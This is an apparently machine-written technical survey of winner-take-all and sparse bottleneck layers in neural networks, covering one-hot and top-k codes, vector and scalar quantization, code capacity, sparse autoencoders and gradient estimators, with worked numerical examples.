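# Winner-Take-All Layers as One-Hot and Sparse Bottlenecks in Neural Networks

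## What a winner-take-all layer computes

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each number in a layer's output is the activity of one unit, and in most layers every unit outputs a graded value. In a winner-take-all (WTA) layer, the unit with the largest value outputs 1 and every other unit outputs 0. The layer's output therefore picks out one of a fixed set of alternatives, much as a word or a category label does.

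A winner-take-all layer makes discrete choices, which are easy to count, store and inspect. *Discovering Discrete Distributed Representations with Iterative Competitive Learning* (Mozer, 1990) recommended discrete codes because people can analyse them fairly easily and readily measure how much information they hold. But layers that make discrete choices are difficult to train, and much of the research on them deals with that problem.

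### From scores to codes

Each unit i enters the competition with a number a_i, its score, which many papers call a logit or a pre-activation. Usually the score is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs plus a constant, the bias. The hard WTA function then gives

y_i = 1 if a_i > a_j for every other unit j, and y_i = 0 otherwise.

The layer outputs a one-hot vector, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Ties need a convention, such as choosing the first tied unit in the list.

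If four units have scores (1, 2, −1, 0.5), the output is (0, 1, 0, 0) because unit 2 has the highest score. The output doesn't depend on how large its lead is, so scores of (1, 200, −1, 0.5) give the same result.

A top-k layer, also known as k-winners-take-all, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to 0. With k = 2, the example becomes (1, 2, 0, 0). Some authors replace the surviving scores with 1s, which gives (1, 1, 0, 0). Usage varies between these two versions even when there is a single winner. *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) first defines a hard WTA whose winner keeps its score, then replaces that score with a 1 because its spiking network uses binary pulses to communicate.

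The softmax function makes the choice gradual. It divides every score by a positive number T, the temperature, takes exponentials, and scales the results so that they sum to 1:

p_i = exp(a_i/T) / Σ_j exp(a_j/T).

The name "soft max" comes from Bridle's 1989 paper *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks…*, which sought classifier outputs that behave like probabilities. Bridle chose the name because the function keeps the rank order of the scores and is a differentiable generalisation of picking the maximum.

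In 1993, Elfadel and Wyatt derived the softmax from the hard WTA function in *The "Softmax" Nonlinearity*. The WTA output is the one-hot vector z that maximizes z·a. If z is instead drawn at random from all one-hot vectors with probability proportional to exp(z·a/T), its expected value is the softmax. As T falls towards 0, the softmax of any set of distinct scores approaches the WTA output, and as T grows, every entry approaches 1/n, where n is the number of units.

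The last variant, the grouped one-hot code, splits the units into groups and runs a separate WTA competition in each. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein, 2026) calls this a multi-WTA head. It suits inputs that vary in several ways at once, since one group can represent an object's colour and another its position. With units 1 and 2 in one group and units 3 and 4 in the other, the example gives (0, 1, 0, 1). Unit 4 wins with a score of 0.5 while unit 1 loses with a score of 1, because each unit competes only within its own group.

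| Function applied to (1, 2, −1, 0.5) | Output |
|---|---|
| Hard WTA | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Top-k, k = 2, values kept | (1, 2, 0, 0) |
| Softmax, T = 10 | (0.258, 0.285, 0.211, 0.245) |
| Softmax, T = 1 | (0.224, 0.609, 0.030, 0.136) |
| Softmax, T = 0.25 | (0.018, 0.980, 0.000, 0.002) |
| Grouped one-hot, two groups of two | (0, 1, 0, 1) |

### Looking up a row in a table

What a one-hot vector does to the next layer is very simple. Suppose the next layer is linear, with a weight matrix W that has one row per unit:

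- row 1: (5, 0)
- row 2: (1, 3)
- row 3: (2, 2)
- row 4: (0, 4)

Multiplying (0, 1, 0, 0) by W multiplies row 2 by 1 and the other rows by 0, so the product is row 2, (1, 3). A WTA layer followed by a linear layer is therefore a table lookup. The winning unit determines which row of W the linear layer returns. The rows are learned in training, and neighbouring rows need not be similar.

The other codes combine rows. The grouped code (0, 1, 0, 1) adds one row from each group, (1, 3) + (0, 4) = (1, 7). Top-2 adds two rows weighted by their scores, 1·(5, 0) + 2·(1, 3) = (7, 6). The softmax at T = 1 blends all four rows into about (1.79, 2.43), a vector that is not in the table. Gutheil and colleagues also read out their grouped code by adding rows, then apply a sigmoid, which maps each sum to a value between 0 and 1. They omit the bias because every code contains the same number of 1s, so any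 constant can be built into the rows.

### Choosing the nearest code vector

A second equivalence connects WTA layers to vector quantization, a data compression technique. Vector quantization keeps a table of vectors, called the codebook, and replaces each input with the nearest row. *Transformer-VQ* (2023) defines it as finding the index of the row with the smallest squared distance from the input, then outputting that row. The first step is a competition, which *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers* (2018) describes as a winner-takes-all rule over distances.

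It is also a competition of the ordinary kind, with scores that a standard layer can compute. For an input x and a code vector e, the squared distance is

‖x − e‖² = ‖x‖² − 2 e·x + ‖e‖².

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every code vector, so it cannot affect which one is nearest. Dropping it and dividing by −2 leaves the score

e·x − ½‖e‖².

The score of a code vector e is a weighted sum of the inputs, with e as the weights and −½‖e‖² as the bias. The code vector with the highest score is the one nearest the input, and the table lookup returns it. Vector quantization is thus a WTA layer followed by a linear layer, and both layers use the same matrix.

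Without the bias, a code vector far from the input can win because it is long. For example, let x = (1, 1), with code vectors (1, 0.5) and (3, 3). The plain products e·x are 1.5 and 6, so the far vector wins. With the bias, the scores are 0.875 and −3, and the near vector wins. A designer can leave the bias out only when all code vectors have the same length. Mozer objected to a rival model because it ranked units by the plain product, which made it difficult to say what aspect of the input the winner had captured.

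Neural network researchers and compression engineers independently developed some of the same methods. Mozer's scheme ran several competitions in sequence, subtracted the winner's weight vector from the input after each, and reconstructed the input by adding up the winners' weight vectors. He then discovered, to his dismay, that engineers already had virtually the same procedure, called multistep vector quantization.

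### Why the layer is a bottleneck

A WTA layer is a bottleneck when the later layers receive information about the input only through its code. If two inputs have the same winner, every later layer computes the same thing for both. With n units and one winner, the network can produce at most n different outputs, and the code carries at most log₂ n bits, or 2 bits for the four units above.

A softmax does not restrict information in this way, even when its output is sharply peaked. The difference between two scores equals T·ln(p_i/p_j), so a later layer could in principle recover all the score differences. In the example at T = 1, ln(0.609/0.224) recovers the difference of 1 between the two highest scores. A top-k layer that keeps its values falls in between, because it discards the losing scores but passes on real numbers for the winning ones.

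Whether a WTA layer is a bottleneck depends as much on its position in the network as on its function. Gutheil and colleagues place their competing groups directly before the final readout, with no path around them. Zhou and colleagues use WTA inside attention, the part of a language model that selects which other words to use when processing a given word. The network adds the layer's input back to its output, so information can bypass the competition and the layer selects without being a bottleneck. The restriction can also be looser during training. In *Generalized Radius and Integrated Codebook Transforms for Differentiable Vector Quantization* (2026), the decoder, which rebuilds the input, may receive a smooth substitute for the code during training, but it receives only the hard choice in normal use.

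The hard choice makes the layer difficult to train by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would change the output. In the example, raising unit 1's score from 1 to 1.9 doesn't change the output, but raising it just past 2 makes the output jump. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump. Designers substitute an artificial derivative, most often with a straight-through estimator, which makes the hard choice in the forward pass and uses a smooth function's derivative in the backward pass.

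The other difficulty is that some units may never win. If training updates only the winners, a unit that starts with scores too low to win on any input stays unchanged, and its position in the code goes unused. Such dead units can make up most of a layer.

### From cortex to deep networks

The idea of competing units comes from neuroscience. In the cortex, excitatory neurons drive inhibitory neurons, which damp the excitatory ones, so a strongly active cell tends to silence its neighbours. Physiologists call this lateral inhibition.

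Learning by competition has roots in Frank Rosenblatt's work on perceptrons, the simple learning networks of the late 1950s. Rumelhart and Zipser (1986), in *Competitive Learning*, describe how Rosenblatt tried to get a perceptron to sort patterns into two classes without a teacher. His first rule strengthened the active connections for patterns in one class and weakened them for patterns in the other. Eventually every pattern ended up in a single class, because whichever class began with a majority received most of the reinforcement and its weights grew without limit. Rosenblatt solved this by shrinking all weights by a fixed fraction before each increase, which made an even split stable. The characteristic failure of winner-take-all layers is still that one unit wins for every input.

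In the 1970s, models began to resemble the cortex more closely. Von der Malsburg (1973), in *Self-Organization of Orientation Sensitive Cells in the Striate Cortex*, simulated a sheet of 338 neurones with random connections to a "retina" of 19 cells and showed it nine bars of light. A simple learning procedure was enough to give the neurones some essential properties of cells in the visual cortex, without the special prior wiring that earlier models had assumed. Kunihiko Fukushima and Stephen Grossberg published related models in 1975 and 1976.

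Rumelhart and Zipser studied the simplest member of this family. Their units form separate clusters. In each cluster, the winner outputs 1, the others output 0, and only the winner moves its weights towards the input. A cluster of M units encodes a feature with M possible values, which makes the layer an early grouped one-hot code. In one experiment, they presented the letter pairs AA, AB, BA and BB as dot patterns. A cluster of two units learned to detect which letter was in one position, sometimes the first and sometimes the second. A cluster of four units learned to detect the four pairs. With the same data, the number of competing units determined which regularity the code captured.

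Competition entered deep networks trained by gradient descent in a milder form. *Compete to Compute* (Srivastava, Masci and colleagues, 2013) replaced the usual activation functions with blocks of two units in which the winner keeps its score and the loser outputs 0. Because the winner passes on a real number, an ordinary error signal can flow back through it. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the network misclassified 1.28% of test images without using the layout of the pixels. Rectified linear units, which pass positive sums and set negative ones to 0, did about equally well under comparable conditions, with an error of 1.30% when trained with dropout, a method that switches off units at random during training.

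Srivastava and colleagues also measured forgetting by training networks on the digits 0 to 4, then on 5 to 9, and testing them again on 0 to 4. Average error on the first set rose from 1.55% to 6.12% with competing blocks, from 1.30% to 16.63% with rectified linear units, and from 1.38% to 57.84% with sigmoid units. They attribute the smaller rise with competing blocks to specialisation, in which training on new digits mostly changes units that the old digits do not use. However, the test covered one easy dataset, and half the units in each layer were active at any time, so it is weak evidence about layers with a single winner.

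### How much one competition can compute

Maass (2000), in *On the Computational Power of Winner-Take-All*, proved that a layer that only reports which number is largest can still compute a lot. Maass compared it with the threshold gate, a unit that outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set value. A single threshold gate cannot compute the exclusive-or of two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, but two layers of gates can.

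One WTA layer can compute the exclusive-or of two bits. Let s be the sum of the bits, and give three units the scores 0.5, 2s − 1.5 and s. When s = 0, the scores are 0.5, −1.5 and 0, and unit 1 wins. When s = 1, they are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and unit 3 wins. When s = 2, they are 0.5, 2.5 and 2, and unit 2 wins. Unit 3 wins only when exactly one bit is 1, so its output is the exclusive-or.

Maass's theorem generalises this trick by showing that a single k-winners-take-all unit can reproduce any two-layer circuit of threshold gates that has one output. Maass uses "unit" or "gate" for the whole competition, with outputs of 1 and 0.

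1. Rewrite the circuit so that its output is 1 exactly when at least k of its n hidden gates fire. Duplicating gates makes every output weight +1 or −1, and replacing each gate of weight −1 by its opposite removes the minus signs.
2. Gate j fires when the sum of its positively weighted inputs, P_j, is at least N_j + θ_j. Here N_j is the sum of its negatively weighted inputs with the signs reversed, and θ_j is its threshold.
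3. Give one competitor the score P_1 + … + P_n. For each gate j, add a rival whose score is the same sum with P_j replaced by N_j + θ_j. The rival fails to beat the first competitor exactly when gate j fires.
4. At least k gates fire exactly when at most n − k rivals beat the first competitor, which means that it is among the n − k + 1 highest. Its output bit is the output of the circuit.

The match can fail on a set of inputs of measure zero, where scores tie, but a small shift of the constants prevents this for any finite set of inputs. One such competition can therefore compute any Boolean function. Every input weight in the construction is positive. Maass took this as relevant to the cortex, where at most 15% of neurons are inhibitory, because a circuit could confine inhibition to the competition without losing computing power.

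Conversely, replacing a winner-take-all operation with threshold gates takes many gates. Maass states in *Neural Computation with Winner-Take-All as the Only Nonlinear Operation*, a short version of the work from 1999, that any feedforward circuit of threshold gates needs at least n(n − 1)/2 + n gates to find the largest of n numbers. For a thousand numbers, that is 500,500 gates. Maass also proved that one soft competition can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded domain as closely as desired. Its outputs are based on the rank of each score, however, so the theorem does not directly apply to the softmax.

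The layer needed to compute an arbitrary function can be very large. The number of competitors grows with the number of hidden gates in the corresponding threshold circuit, and Rumelhart and Zipser recall that Rosenblatt's general two-layer solution for N bits needed 2^N units. The theorem guarantees a layer of reasonable size only for functions that a reasonably small threshold circuit can compute.

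The proof's more important limitation for training is that it starts from a circuit that already computes the function and translates its weights. It contains no learning rule and gives no reason to expect that gradient descent, or any other procedure that starts from random weights and examples, would arrive at the same scores. It also doesn't require the winners to mean anything, since the construction reads one output bit and ignores the rest. Gutheil and colleagues have a theorem about what a perfectly trained WTA bottleneck must contain, but they still asked whether such a network can be trained at all, and they expected many local optima, states that no small change of the weights improves.

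## Choosing the number of winners and groups

Before training a winner-take-all layer, a designer has to decide how many units can win for each input and whether the units compete in one group or several. These choices limit how much information about the input can reach later layers.

### Counting the codes

A layer that can produce N different codes carries at most log₂ N bits, so finding its capacity is a matter of counting.

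- **One winner among K units.** There are K codes, and the capacity is log₂ K bits.
- **m groups of K units, with one winner in each.** Every choice in one group can occur with every choice in the others. That gives K × K × … × K = K^m codes, or m·log₂ K bits.
- **Any k winners among n units.** There are n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1) ways to pick k units in order. The order doesn't matter, so dividing by the k! possible orders gives the number of codes, C(n,k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!), and the capacity is log₂ C(n,k) bits.

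The same 25 units can therefore have very different capacities:

| Shape of the code | Number of codes | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One winner among 25 | 25 | 4.6 |
| Five groups of five, one winner in each | 3,125 | 11.6 |
| Any five of 25 | 53,130 | 15.7 |

The last two shapes both have five winners. Every grouped code is also one of the 53,130 codes in the last row, but the grouping rule allows only one in 17 of them, which reduces the layer's maximum capacity by 4.1 bits.

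Small groups use units more efficiently than large ones. A group of K units has a capacity of (log₂ K)/K bits per unit, which is 0.50 for pairs, 0.53 for groups of three, 0.46 for groups of five and 0.19 for a group of 25. But capacity alone can't settle the choice, because 25 units would have the highest capacity, 25 bits, with no competition and each unit switching on or off independently. Competition lowers capacity but makes the codes easier to read, store or search.

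### What the count leaves out

A layer reaches its capacity only if all its codes occur equally often. The information it carries is the entropy of its codes, Σ p·log₂(1/p), where p is the frequency of each code. Suppose one of the 25 units wins on 90% of inputs and the other 24 share the rest equally. The entropy is then 0.93 bits instead of 4.6. Researchers often report the usage perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the entropy. In this example it is 1.9 out of a possible 25.

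Groups can also waste capacity by repeating one another. If five groups of five units always choose the unit in the same position, the layer produces only five codes and carries 2.3 bits, even if each group uses its units evenly. *BitSparse* (2026), which presents a method for compressing stored activations, proves that uneven use and correlations between units can only lower the entropy.

Counting patterns underestimates how much information a top-k layer can carry if it keeps the winners' values. In the model behind *BitSparse*, a positive number stored in 16 bits can carry up to 15 bits, since its sign is already known. Five winners could add up to 75 bits to the 15.7 bits of their pattern.

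In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) made a more cautious estimate for sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild another network's activations from a wide code with few active units. They allowed 7 bits for each active unit's value and log₂ D bits to identify that unit among D units. An autoencoder with 25,000 units, 65 of them active, trained on the language model GPT-2 then needs 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 bits for each token, a word or piece of a word. This is an upper bound, because listing the units one by one also records their order, which carries no information. Without the order, identifying the active units takes log₂ C(25,000, 65) ≈ 647 bits, and their values add 455.

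### One large group or many small ones

The advantage of one large group is that no row in the next layer's table constrains another, but it needs many more units for the same capacity. A capacity of 16 bits takes 65,536 units in one group but only 512 in two groups of 256.

A single group also has to treat every combination of properties as a separate category, so a red square and a red circle share no units. With one group for colour and another for shape, both activate the same unit for red. However, if one of these groups has more units than its property has values, it may split one value among several units.

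Ayonrinde and colleagues found a similar loss of shared parts in sparse autoencoders trained on handwritten digits. They compared networks of different widths that reconstructed the digits equally well. Features resembled whole digits in the widest networks, which had the fewest active units, and small fragments in narrow networks with many active units. Networks between these extremes gave the shortest description, counting the bits for both the positions and values of the active units. Their features resembled pen strokes, which could appear in several digits.

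They also considered the extreme case of a one-hot code for GPT-2, with a unit for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Identifying one of these 50,257^128 units takes about 1,999 bits, more than the 1,405 bits of the sparse code. (Their paper gives 13,993 bits, which is 7 × 1,999, but their formula adds the 7 instead of multiplying by it.) The comparison somewhat favours the sparse code, because the sparse code loses 7% of the variance in the activations and the one-hot code loses none.

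Groups also make codes quick to search. *Composite Code Sparse Autoencoders for first stage retrieval* (2022) describes a system that gives each document a code of C groups with L units each, which takes C·log₂ L bits to store. Each unit has a list of the documents for which it won. A query has one winner per group, so the search reads C lists. If the lists are equally long, it scores at most CN/L of the N documents, or at most one in 32 with eight groups of 256 units. Uneven winning therefore slows the search as well as wasting bits.

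Some designers have used more units than the code needs, to protect against units that stop responding. In *Whetstone* (2018), Severa, Vineyard and colleagues trained networks whose units gradually sharpened into on-off switches. With one output unit for each of the ten digits in MNIST, a unit sometimes stopped responding to any input, and the network then misclassified that entire digit, which lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points. With two units per digit, they saw this failure once in 30 runs. With four, they never saw it, and accuracy reached 99.24%, higher than with eight or 16. The resulting 40 output units still distinguished only ten classes, or 3.3 bits.

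### Whether winners should keep their values

Keeping the winners' activation values makes reconstruction more accurate but can make units harder to interpret, because a unit in a sparse autoencoder may have a clear meaning only when it is strongly active. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) tries to remove this ambiguity by replacing the winners' values with 1s.

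Most of the experiments used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the output of a network component from its input. To measure interpretability, a language model wrote a description of each unit and then tried to predict from it where the unit was active. In the small language model SmolLM2-135M, binary units scored at least as well as units that kept their values, at every layer and every k. But the binary transcoders were less accurate, since the language model predicted text less well when one replaced its own component.

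The gain in interpretability also depended on how the units were weighted. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each unit by how often it was active, the units with values scored slightly higher than the binary ones. Some binary units were active on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, whereas no unit with values was active on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that information from weak activations had moved into these frequently active units, and they advise against binary codes for most purposes. In a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, binary units scored higher even on one of the weighted measures (0.801 versus 0.658), but that comparison rests on a single training run.

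The same experiments give a practical reason to use groups. Quirke and colleagues found that training a top-k layer with Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the competition, could be unstable. Training was reliable once they divided the units into k groups and kept the largest score in each.

Whole groups can also compete, with every unit in a winning group keeping its value. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) calls these groups blocks. If 25 units are divided into five blocks of five, identifying one winning block takes 2.3 bits, compared with 15.7 for identifying any five winning units. The layer can use the saved bits to encode the units' values. For activations from the image model DINOv3, describing the data with blocks took fewer bits than with single units at every network width and number of winners tested, and the best block size was between two and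 four.

Blocks suit properties that vary continuously. The image model InceptionV1 has units that respond to curves at different orientations. An ordinary sparse autoencoder divided these orientations among many units, each covering a narrow range, while a single block covered all of them and encoded the angle in its values. A strict one-hot code would have to divide the angle into discrete steps.

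### A fixed or a pooled number of winners

Designers usually guess the value of k in a top-k layer. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) trained sparse autoencoders with 8,192 units on three image models and two datasets to measure the effect of k. In all six combinations, raising k from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but made the average unit less specific, as measured by the similarity of the images that activated it. For the CLIP model on ImageNet photographs, the share of variance explained rose from 77.5% to 87.3%, while the specificity score fell from 0.498 to 0.424. The best k therefore depends on how the designer weighs reconstruction against specificity.

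A fixed k gives simple and complicated inputs the same number of winners. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead selects winners across a batch, the set of inputs that a network processes together in training. The layer keeps the n × k highest scores in a batch of n inputs, so the number of winners can vary between inputs. Some inputs ended up with one active unit and others with more than 80. Many of the inputs with very few active units were the marker at the start of a text, which carries little information. With the same average number of winners, this method gave lower reconstruction error than a fixed k on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B.

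*Priors in Time* (2025) offers a way to understand the difference between a fixed k and pooling. A fixed k is equivalent to penalizing each active unit, with the penalty set separately for each input so that exactly k units remain. Pooling applies the same penalty across the whole batch, so winners go to the inputs where they help most. The number of winners then varies between inputs, and this count also carries information. If 25 units are each active independently on a fifth of inputs, the average is five winners, and the pattern carries 18.0 bits, compared with 15.7 when there are always exactly five.

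*ISBC* (2026) reports a similar result from a small test that compressed text embeddings of 1,024 numbers into 16 binary units. An older method, ITQ, which rotates the data and keeps the sign of each coordinate, switched on about eight units per document and explained 17.2% of the variance. Forcing exactly six winners from the same rotation reduced this to 15.2%. ISBC's own codes, which averaged about six active units but let the number vary, explained 16.1%. ISBC also uses a different encoder, so the flexible count may explain only part of its advantage over the version with exactly six winners.

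Pooling the competition across a batch doesn't work after training, when the network has to process one input at a time. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replaced the competition at that stage with a single threshold for all units, equal to the average of the lowest winning score in each training batch.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, found that this step can cost more than pooling gains. They trained transcoders for all 36 layers of the language model Qwen3-8B-Base at once, with a budget of 360 winners per token:

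| How the winners compete | Active units per token | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Ten winners in every layer | 360 | 27.64% |
| Pooled over layers | 360 | 27.07% |
| Pooled over layers and batch, in training | 360 | 26.98% |
| The same network with thresholds, in use | 289 | 29.04% |

Zhuo and colleagues gave each unit its own threshold, averaged over the batches in which that unit had won. Rare units win mostly in batches where they are unusually active, so their thresholds were too high and they failed to activate too often. Bussmann and colleagues' single threshold does not have this bias, so the result is stronger evidence against separate thresholds than against pooling.

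Pooling over layers avoids the problem because all the competitors belong to the same token. Pooling moved winners from the last layers, which needed few, to the middle layers, which were hardest to reconstruct. On average, layer 16 received 14.4 winners and layer 36 received 0.9. This method works only in a network that codes many layers together, since an ordinary top-k layer has no second axis to pool over.

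### Rounding on a fixed grid

Scalar quantization replaces the learned codebook with rounding. *Finite Scalar Quantization* (2023) describes a version in which the encoder, the part of the network before the code, outputs a short list of numbers. A squashing function limits each number to a range, and the layer rounds it to one of L levels. With L = 5, for instance, the layer can compute 2·tanh(z) and round the result to −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. An input of z = 0.8 gives 1.33, which rounds to 1.

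Five coordinates, each rounded to one of five levels, have 5⁵ = 3,125 possible codes, as many as five groups of five units with one winner each. Rounding is a competition among the levels, in which the nearest one wins. Unlike the units in a learned group, the levels have fixed positions and a natural order.

When the coordinates have different numbers of levels L_i, the capacity is the sum of log₂ L_i. *Robust Residual Finite Scalar Quantization for Neural Compression* (2025) points out that such a layer has no code vectors to learn, update or restart, so the encoder has to learn to produce numbers that fit the grid. Relying on the encoder this way becomes fragile in a chain of quantizers where each stage codes the error left by the one before, because the encoder hasn't adjusted those errors to fit the later stages' grids.

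### Vector, product and scalar quantization compared

Vector quantization uses one large group. Product quantization cuts the vector into pieces and gives each piece its own codebook, which makes it a grouped one-hot code. Scalar quantization is the extreme case, with one coordinate in each piece.

For the same number of codes, the best vector quantizer is always at least as good as the best of the other two, because every grid of scalar levels is also a list of vectors that a vector quantizer could use. *FibQuant* (2026) applies this argument to compressing a language model's stored keys and values, and attributes part of the advantage to cell shape. Freely chosen code vectors allow cells of more efficient shapes than the rectangular boxes that scalar levels produce.

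A vector quantizer has a larger advantage over a scalar quantizer when the data occupy only a small part of the space. Suppose the points are spread evenly along the diagonal of a square, so their two coordinates are always equal. With 16 codes, a scalar quantizer has four levels per coordinate. Only four of its 16 grid points lie on the diagonal, and the other 12 never win. A vector quantizer can place all 16 on the diagonal, which makes the steps a quarter as long and the squared error one-sixteenth as large.

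In *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization*, Fang, Mou and colleagues (2026) proved more generally that with K codes in d dimensions, the worst-case error of all three methods shrinks in proportion to K^(−2/d). If the data lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, the subspace's dimension replaces d for vector quantization, but it may not for product or scalar quantization.

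They then tested 13 methods on ImageNet photographs. They started with a pretrained image tokenizer, a network that turns pictures into discrete codes and back. They froze its encoder and replaced its quantizer with each method. Each image became 512 vectors with 65,536 possible codes each, or 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits. After fitting each quantizer, they retrained the decoder. They measured distortion (the quantizer's squared error) and r-FID, which compares the statistics of the rebuilt images with those of the originals. Lower is better for both.

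| Method | Groups for each vector | Codes in use | Distortion | r-FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best vector quantizer | 1 of 65,536 | 99.9% | 0.201 | 0.86 |
| Best product quantizer | 2 of 256 | 100% | 0.209 | 0.93 |
| Best scalar quantizer | 16 of 2 levels | 100% | 0.231 | 1.07 |
| Finite scalar quantization | 8 of 4 levels | 100% | 0.272 | 1.23 |
| Vector quantizer, original training method | 1 of 65,536 | 0.2% | 0.422 | 5.05 |

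The best methods of each kind ranked in the order the theory predicts, and did so again on two face datasets. But a vector quantizer also ranked last. Its original training method left it with about 130 active codes, which can carry at most about 7 of the nominal 16 bits. Another vector quantizer used 13.5% of its codes and had a distortion of 0.280, higher than that of finite scalar quantization. One large group works best only if its training method keeps most of the codes in use; otherwise, small groups or a fixed grid are safer.

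Using every code doesn't guarantee good reconstruction either, as the two scalar quantizers in the table show. Across the 13 methods, r-FID had a rank correlation of 0.996 with distortion and −0.540 with the share of codes in use.

Product quantization seems to offer the best trade-off between distortion and codebook size. Its distortion was only 4% higher than that of the best vector quantizer, although its two codebooks for a 16-number vector contain 4,096 numbers in total and the single large codebook contains more than a million. Fang and colleagues saw a similarly small loss when they divided an image's 8,192 bits among more vectors. When they used 1,024 vectors with 256 possible codes each instead of 512 vectors with 65,536 each, r-FID rose from 0.86 to 0.96.

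The setup may favour vector quantization, because the tokenizer's encoder was originally trained with a vector quantizer. Finite scalar quantization relies on the encoder adapting to the grid, which a frozen encoder can't do, although each method did train a few small layers between the encoder and the quantizer. Because of those layers, the quantizers did not all round exactly the same vectors, so the distortion figures are less comparable than the r-FID figures. Fang and colleagues partly addressed the possible advantage for vector quantization with a test on face images that used no pretrained encoder. The best methods finished in the same order, with r-FID values of 3.64, 3.77 and 4.54. But that test had only three convolutional layers before the quantizer, so it remains unclear whether a full-sized encoder trained with the grid from the start would close the gap.

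## Estimating a gradient through the choice of a winner

Backpropagation trains a network by working backwards from the loss, which measures the network's error, and multiplying the gradient by each layer's derivative. A winner-take-all layer has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the gradient becomes zero and backpropagation can't use the loss to adjust the weights in that layer or any before it. Designers therefore replace the derivative with an estimate. These estimates differ in bias, how far their average lies from the true gradient, and in variance, how much single estimates scatter around that average.

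### Where the signal stops

The output of a winner-take-all layer jumps only where two scores tie, and its derivative is zero everywhere else. Real-valued scores almost never tie exactly, so the derivatives computed during training are zero. The layers after the competition still learn normally, because a one-hot vector is an ordinary input to them.

A top-k layer that keeps its winners' values does have a useful derivative. With k = 2, scores of (1, 2, −1, 0.5) give (1, 2, 0, 0), and raising unit 1's score by 0.1 raises its output by 0.1. The derivative is 1 for a winner and 0 for a loser. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) explains the same pattern in programs that choose between two branches. Such a choice amounts to multiplying each branch by a mask, which is 1 for the branch that runs and 0 for the other. The derivative with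 respect to a branch equals its mask, so a gradient of zero is correct for the branch that does not run.

These derivatives show whether a winner's value should rise or fall, but not whether another unit should have won. Losers receive no gradient, which is one reason units in top-k layers die.

Some continuous functions produce exact zeros without a hard choice. Sparsemax subtracts a common threshold from all the scores, sets negative results to 0, and picks the threshold that makes the outputs sum to 1. When the example's scores are divided by a temperature of 2, sparsemax gives (0.25, 0.75, 0, 0). A soft top-k function can work the same way, with each output capped at 1 and the outputs summing to k. For k = 2 and a temperature of 1, it gives (0.75, 1, 0, 0.25). Units with outputs between 0 and 1 have ordinary derivatives, so they need no gradient estimate. But units at 0 have a derivative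 of zero, and at a low enough temperature sparsemax returns a one-hot vector and every derivative is zero. At higher temperatures, the later layers receive graded values, so the layer is no longer a strict one-hot bottleneck.

### Making the choice random

Most estimators start from a layer that, during training, samples its winner from the softmax probabilities p_i at a temperature of 1 instead of always picking the highest score. These probabilities change smoothly with the scores, so the expected loss has a useful gradient even though the loss on any single draw does not.

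Let ℓ_i be the loss when unit i wins. The expected loss is L = Σ_i p_i ℓ_i. Raising the score a_k changes p_k at the rate p_k(1 − p_k) and every other p_i at the rate −p_i p_k. Adding up the effects on L gives the exact gradient:

∂L/∂a_k = p_k (ℓ_k − L).

Gradient descent moves each score against its gradient, so it raises the scores of units whose loss is below average and lowers the others, in proportion to how often each unit wins.

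For example, suppose three units win with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and carry the values (0, 1, 2). The loss is the square of the winner's value, so the three possible losses are 0, 1 and 4, and the expected loss is 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. The exact gradient is

(0.5 × (0 − 1.1), 0.3 × (1 − 1.1), 0.2 × (4 − 1.1)) = (−0.55, −0.03, 0.58).

Gradient descent should raise the first score, raise the second slightly and lower the third. As a check, raising the third score by 0.1 increases the expected loss from 1.10 to 1.16.

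The formula needs ℓ_k for every unit, and computing each one takes a separate forward pass through the rest of the network. A layer with n units therefore needs n passes per input. A layer with several groups needs one pass for every combination of winners, which is 4,096 passes for four groups of eight units and 10³⁰ for 30 groups of ten.

Averaging the derivatives of many random draws does not avoid this problem. Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models*, point out that once the random noise is fixed, the winner is still a step function of the scores. Its derivative is zero for almost every draw, so the average of the derivatives is zero even though the derivative of the average is not. An estimator has to get information about the losing units in some other way.

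### REINFORCE: using only the loss

The oldest general method, REINFORCE, also goes by the name of the score-function estimator. It uses the loss of the unit that won and nothing else. If w is the winner and y is the one-hot output, the estimate is

g_k = ℓ_w (y_k − p_k).

Averaging over the possible winners gives Σ_j p_j ℓ_j (y_k − p_k), with y_k = 1 only when j = k. This equals p_k ℓ_k − p_k L, the exact gradient, so REINFORCE is unbiased. The estimator takes one forward pass and no backward pass through the later layers, so it works even if those layers have no derivatives.

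Its weakness is high variance. In the three-unit example, the estimate is (0, 0, 0) when unit 1 wins, (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2) when unit 2 wins and (−2, −1.2, 3.2) when unit 3 wins. The average is correct, but no single estimate is close to it. The variance grows with the number of groups because they all share one loss, so each group's estimate includes the effects of every other group's random choice.

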